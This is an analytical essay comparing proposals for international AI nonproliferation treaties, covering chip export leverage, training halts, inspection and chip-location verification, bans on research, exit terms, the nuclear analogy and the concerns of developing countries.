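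### Chips in return for regulation

Belfield bases the proposal on the nuclear trade, in which suppliers sell certain materials only to countries that accept inspections. An International AI Agency would set standards for national regulators and check that each country met them. Companies would report their largest training runs in advance, assess the risks, guard the model weights and share the results of safety tests. Later, regulators might also decide whether a company could release a model. A country that wanted chips might then have to stop its companies from publishing dangerous weights, which no chip rule requires today.

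The leverage comes from the small number of suppliers. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, all in the United States or allied countries, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips also become outdated quickly, so a country that lost its certificate would fall behind even if it kept its existing chips. Belfield expects members to enforce the rules out of self-interest, because a "compute haven" with no regulation would undercut them as a tax haven does.

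The proposal is difficult to apply to China. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, because the US worries about Chinese spying and China resents the chip controls. But he also responds to the charge that his agreement would antagonise China by saying it would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. For that to happen, an agency that excludes China would have to be willing to certify it, and China would have to let that agency check its laboratories.

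His reply about China is also out of date. He compared his plan with controls that cut off all access to advanced chips, but the United States has since licensed the H200 for export to China. He also dismissed the objection that his agreement would encourage smuggling, saying that smuggling was fairly insignificant. That is hard to reconcile with the later estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024.

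### A halt that binds the leader too

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5 took about 66 times that many, on Epoch AI's speculative estimate, and Kimi K2.5 took almost six times as many. Any run above 10²² operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and the developer would have to show its code and data.

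Within 120 days, members would have to bring every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is about 253,000, and the American limit on remote access by Chinese companies is 47 times as high. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

Fear of further spread is clearest in the trade rules. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both Washington and Beijing, because a country might join, build factories and then leave. Members would normally sell neither to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries and use hosted models, although the drafters suggest that members could end both. If an outsider, or a member that cheated, tried to build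 superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. This draft would make the leader stop as well, and Scher and colleagues admit that it gives up the American lead. In the bargaining formula used earlier, that makes P, the value of the lead, very large. The United States would sign only if it thought H, the harm, was even larger. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough, but they judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree. The capability that Scher and colleagues fear also doesn't exist yet, and an American company could create it as easily as a Chinese one.

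The draft's inspection rules have a weakness. A surprise visit to a suspected site would require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory and leave the other to rely on spies and satellites. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a council of 15 that approves such visits by majority vote. This removes the veto, but the United States and China would probably both refuse these terms, because other countries could then send inspectors into their laboratories without their consent.

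### Could rivals agree only about third parties?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let the great powers continue to develop AI. In Hatz's summary, each power would be deterred from seeking dominance by the prospect that the others would sabotage its project, an idea the three call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The nonproliferation part of their strategy is aimed at rogue actors and calls for control over chips, better protection of model weights, and technical safeguards against misuse.

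This would require much less of the leader than a halt would, and it could suit a rival that also fears terrorists. But like the protocol Bessent described in May, it would require the most of Chinese developers, who would have to stop publishing their best models. The strategy doesn't depend on paying them for this, so China would have to consider the danger serious enough to accept losing users abroad.

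Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has published a proposal for an "AI cartel". In an ordinary cartel, the main suppliers restrict what they sell, and each is tempted to cheat because it gains customers when the others hold back. An agreement not to publish the weights of strong models would create the same temptation. Everyone would at least see if a member published weights, but a secret transfer to an ally would be much harder to detect.

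A cartel earns more when its product is scarce, whether or not the product is dangerous, so countries outside it would have trouble telling whether its restrictions were meant to improve safety or keep prices high. The members could address that suspicion by selling hosted access cheaply to everyone who passed a security check, which a cartel that cared only about profit would not do.

### What could inspectors check?

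Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could locate data centres with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably those with 10,000, from their size and power use. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Their own threshold is 16, so enforcing it would also depend on sales records, police work and informants.

Once inspectors have listed a chip, they can check its location remotely by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip is at most 200 kilometres away if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The check only works if nobody has extracted the secret key that identifies the chip.

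Checking what the chips are doing is harder. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow cables between them would prevent training but still let finished models run. This difference is becoming less clear, however, because some post-training methods use much of their computing to have the model produce answers to learn from. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. Scher and colleagues think that reliable monitoring built into chips is two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

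When customers use a hosted model, any evidence of misuse is in the provider's records. Companies already look for customers who try to make biological weapons, but it is unclear how many they miss. A foreign inspector would learn customers' secrets by reading their conversations, but might miss misuse by looking only at totals. One compromise would be to restrict certain chips to running approved models. This would show which model customers were using, but not what they used it for.

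None of the three proposals makes hosted access its main offer, although it is the easiest thing for a leader to lend. The events of June 2026 suggest why others might not accept it in exchange for restraint. A government that had given up its own programme in return for the use of Fable 5 would have lost that use overnight.

For weights, inspectors can check how well a company guards the copies it declares. They can't show that no other copy exists.

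### Can anyone verify a ban on research?

Limits on computing would weaken quickly if research continued. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, which nobody would be monitoring, could do that in nine days. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

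In his 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways to verify compliance with such a ban or support it. Some have good precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could have them too. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other ideas are weaker. Scher includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work for screening. Members of the chemical weapons treaty can demand inspections at short notice, but none has ever done so.

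An indirect check may be more useful against known companies. If a new model is much better than its declared training can explain, its developer has probably used forbidden methods. This check would not detect a secret project that never submitted its model for testing.

Scher guesses informally that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Even if he is right, nobody knows how much progress the remaining researchers would make, especially with help from AI systems. These systems are harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring everything they do would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

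### The models already published

Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and published the weights of many of them. The draft would instead limit further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. Sixteen unmonitored H100s would reach that limit in about 73 days. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing, so the limit would restrain a company that wanted to improve a published model much more than a criminal who wanted to misuse it.

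Open models that are already published reduce what each side can gain from a deal. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an agreement cut the chance of spread from 30% to 10%, which was worth 20 to a leader that gave up 12. If published models kept the chance at 25% even with an agreement, the leader would gain 5, less than the 12 it would give up, and would refuse. The other side would also have less reason to agree, because a country that can download Kimi K3.1 Pro will not give up much for the use of a slightly better American model.

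Published models normally become outdated within months. If all large training stopped, the ones already published would stay close to the best in the world until it resumed. Defenders would have time to catch up with a threat that had stopped growing, but criminals would have the same time to learn how to use the models.

The drafters wanted an agreement before anyone had trained a model that could cause catastrophic harm just by running, because inspectors would otherwise have to control the use of models as well as their training. The open models of 2026 probably can't cause such harm yet. But Kimi K3 has already completed AISI's simulated attack once, and an agreement that controls only training becomes less useful with each stronger release.

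### How would a country leave?

Governments will hesitate to sign a treaty that they can't leave or that their rivals can leave easily. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, none of which specifies conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit terms mostly deal with a single member that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

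For AI, Finke recommends a halt of fixed length. Members would set up an organisation at the start, and when the halt ended, it would specify the conditions for developing AI safely. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to end in five years could spend the fifth year preparing for a race. A halt that lasted until experts agreed that AI was safe would avoid this, but governments might not accept the experts' judgement on a matter of national security.

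Finke and Scher's group disagree about how much notice a departing member should give. Finke suggests four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider had bought enough chips for the largest permitted training run and was starting to build a data centre, members would be free to respond by the time it was ready. Scher's group wants twelve months, during which the departing country would hand over its large groups of chips or make them unusable.

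The longer notice period protects members from a country that leaves, while the shorter one protects them from a country that never joined. Each government would presumably want its rival to give long notice but want to be able to leave quickly itself. A country that leaves because it thinks its survival is at stake will also not want to hand over its data centres, so the duty to surrender chips is hardest to enforce when it matters most. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and stayed out despite the sanctions that followed. The drafters suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could shut the other's down, but these switches would be very attractive targets for hackers.

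### Is nuclear control the wrong model?

All three proposals borrow from nuclear history. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in 2025 that nonproliferation is the wrong framework because AI is a general-purpose technology. In her survey, Hatz finds the same objection in several works, along with others: software is hard to detect, private companies lead the research, the technology changes quickly, and governments lack the agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

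The objection is strongest against denial. A country without enrichment plants can still buy reactor fuel and generate electricity. But the chips that train a dangerous model also train models for hospitals, translators and banks, so a country that cannot buy them loses much that has nothing to do with weapons. Belfield replies that his rules would leave almost all computing unaffected, since he wants to control fewer than one in 400,000 chips. That answers the worry about phones and laptops, but the AI industry depends on those few chips, so their small share understates what an excluded country would lose.

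Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry. It also offers a reason to avoid plans that would lock in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union thought the Baruch Plan would. And it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since statesmen once took plans as radical as Baruch's seriously. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that a nuclear-style agreement would work for AI, and Hatz does not claim that it would.

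Mauricio Baker, whose work she surveys, thinks AI could become about as manageable as nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips. Sastry and colleagues, whom she also covers, favour controlling chips too, but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that released weights have no nuclear equivalent. These views on verification can both be right, because the nuclear model suits an agreement to limit how much computing a government can use but offers little help with weights that are already on thousands of servers.

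### What countries without frontier models ask for

Many of the governments these plans would bind have had no part in writing them. An advisory body to the UN secretary-general reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international efforts to govern AI. It also found that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country.

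That July, more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution in the UN General Assembly calling for help in building developing countries' AI capacity and for a non-discriminatory business environment. In August 2025 the Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Its agreed subjects include safe and trustworthy AI, as well as developing countries' lack of capacity, and open-source software, open data and open models. These countries therefore treat published models partly as a benefit they want to keep. An agreement that ended publication would take away the most capable AI they can run without anyone's permission.

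China has offered to speak for this group. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He named the shortage of chips as one obstacle. China gains from presenting chip controls as exclusion, because the controls are aimed mainly at China and because its companies supply the open models that poorer countries use. But the complaint predates China's interest in it, and many non-aligned countries have said much the same about limits on uranium enrichment.

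Most of these countries' public demands are about exclusion more than safety, but their conduct is less uniform. Singapore responded to the November chip rule by offering more inspections, and the United Arab Emirates accepted strict conditions to get American chips. Both can accept controls without believing the chips are dangerous, as long as they get the chips. Belfield expects that such large importers would resent having to wait for a certificate.

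An agreement could offer outsiders more than a promise of safety. Hatz describes a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues for an "NPT+", which would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with rules on its use and a share in the benefits. An agreement could also give outsiders votes. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, ten of the fifteen council seats go to elected members from different regions, and every member has a vote in a general conference. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would decide whether a university in Kenya or Brazil could train a medium-sized model, and both would see its data. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who holds power over AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few countries have to approve a change. This arrangement would also confirm other countries' suspicion that such agreements serve the countries leading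 in AI.
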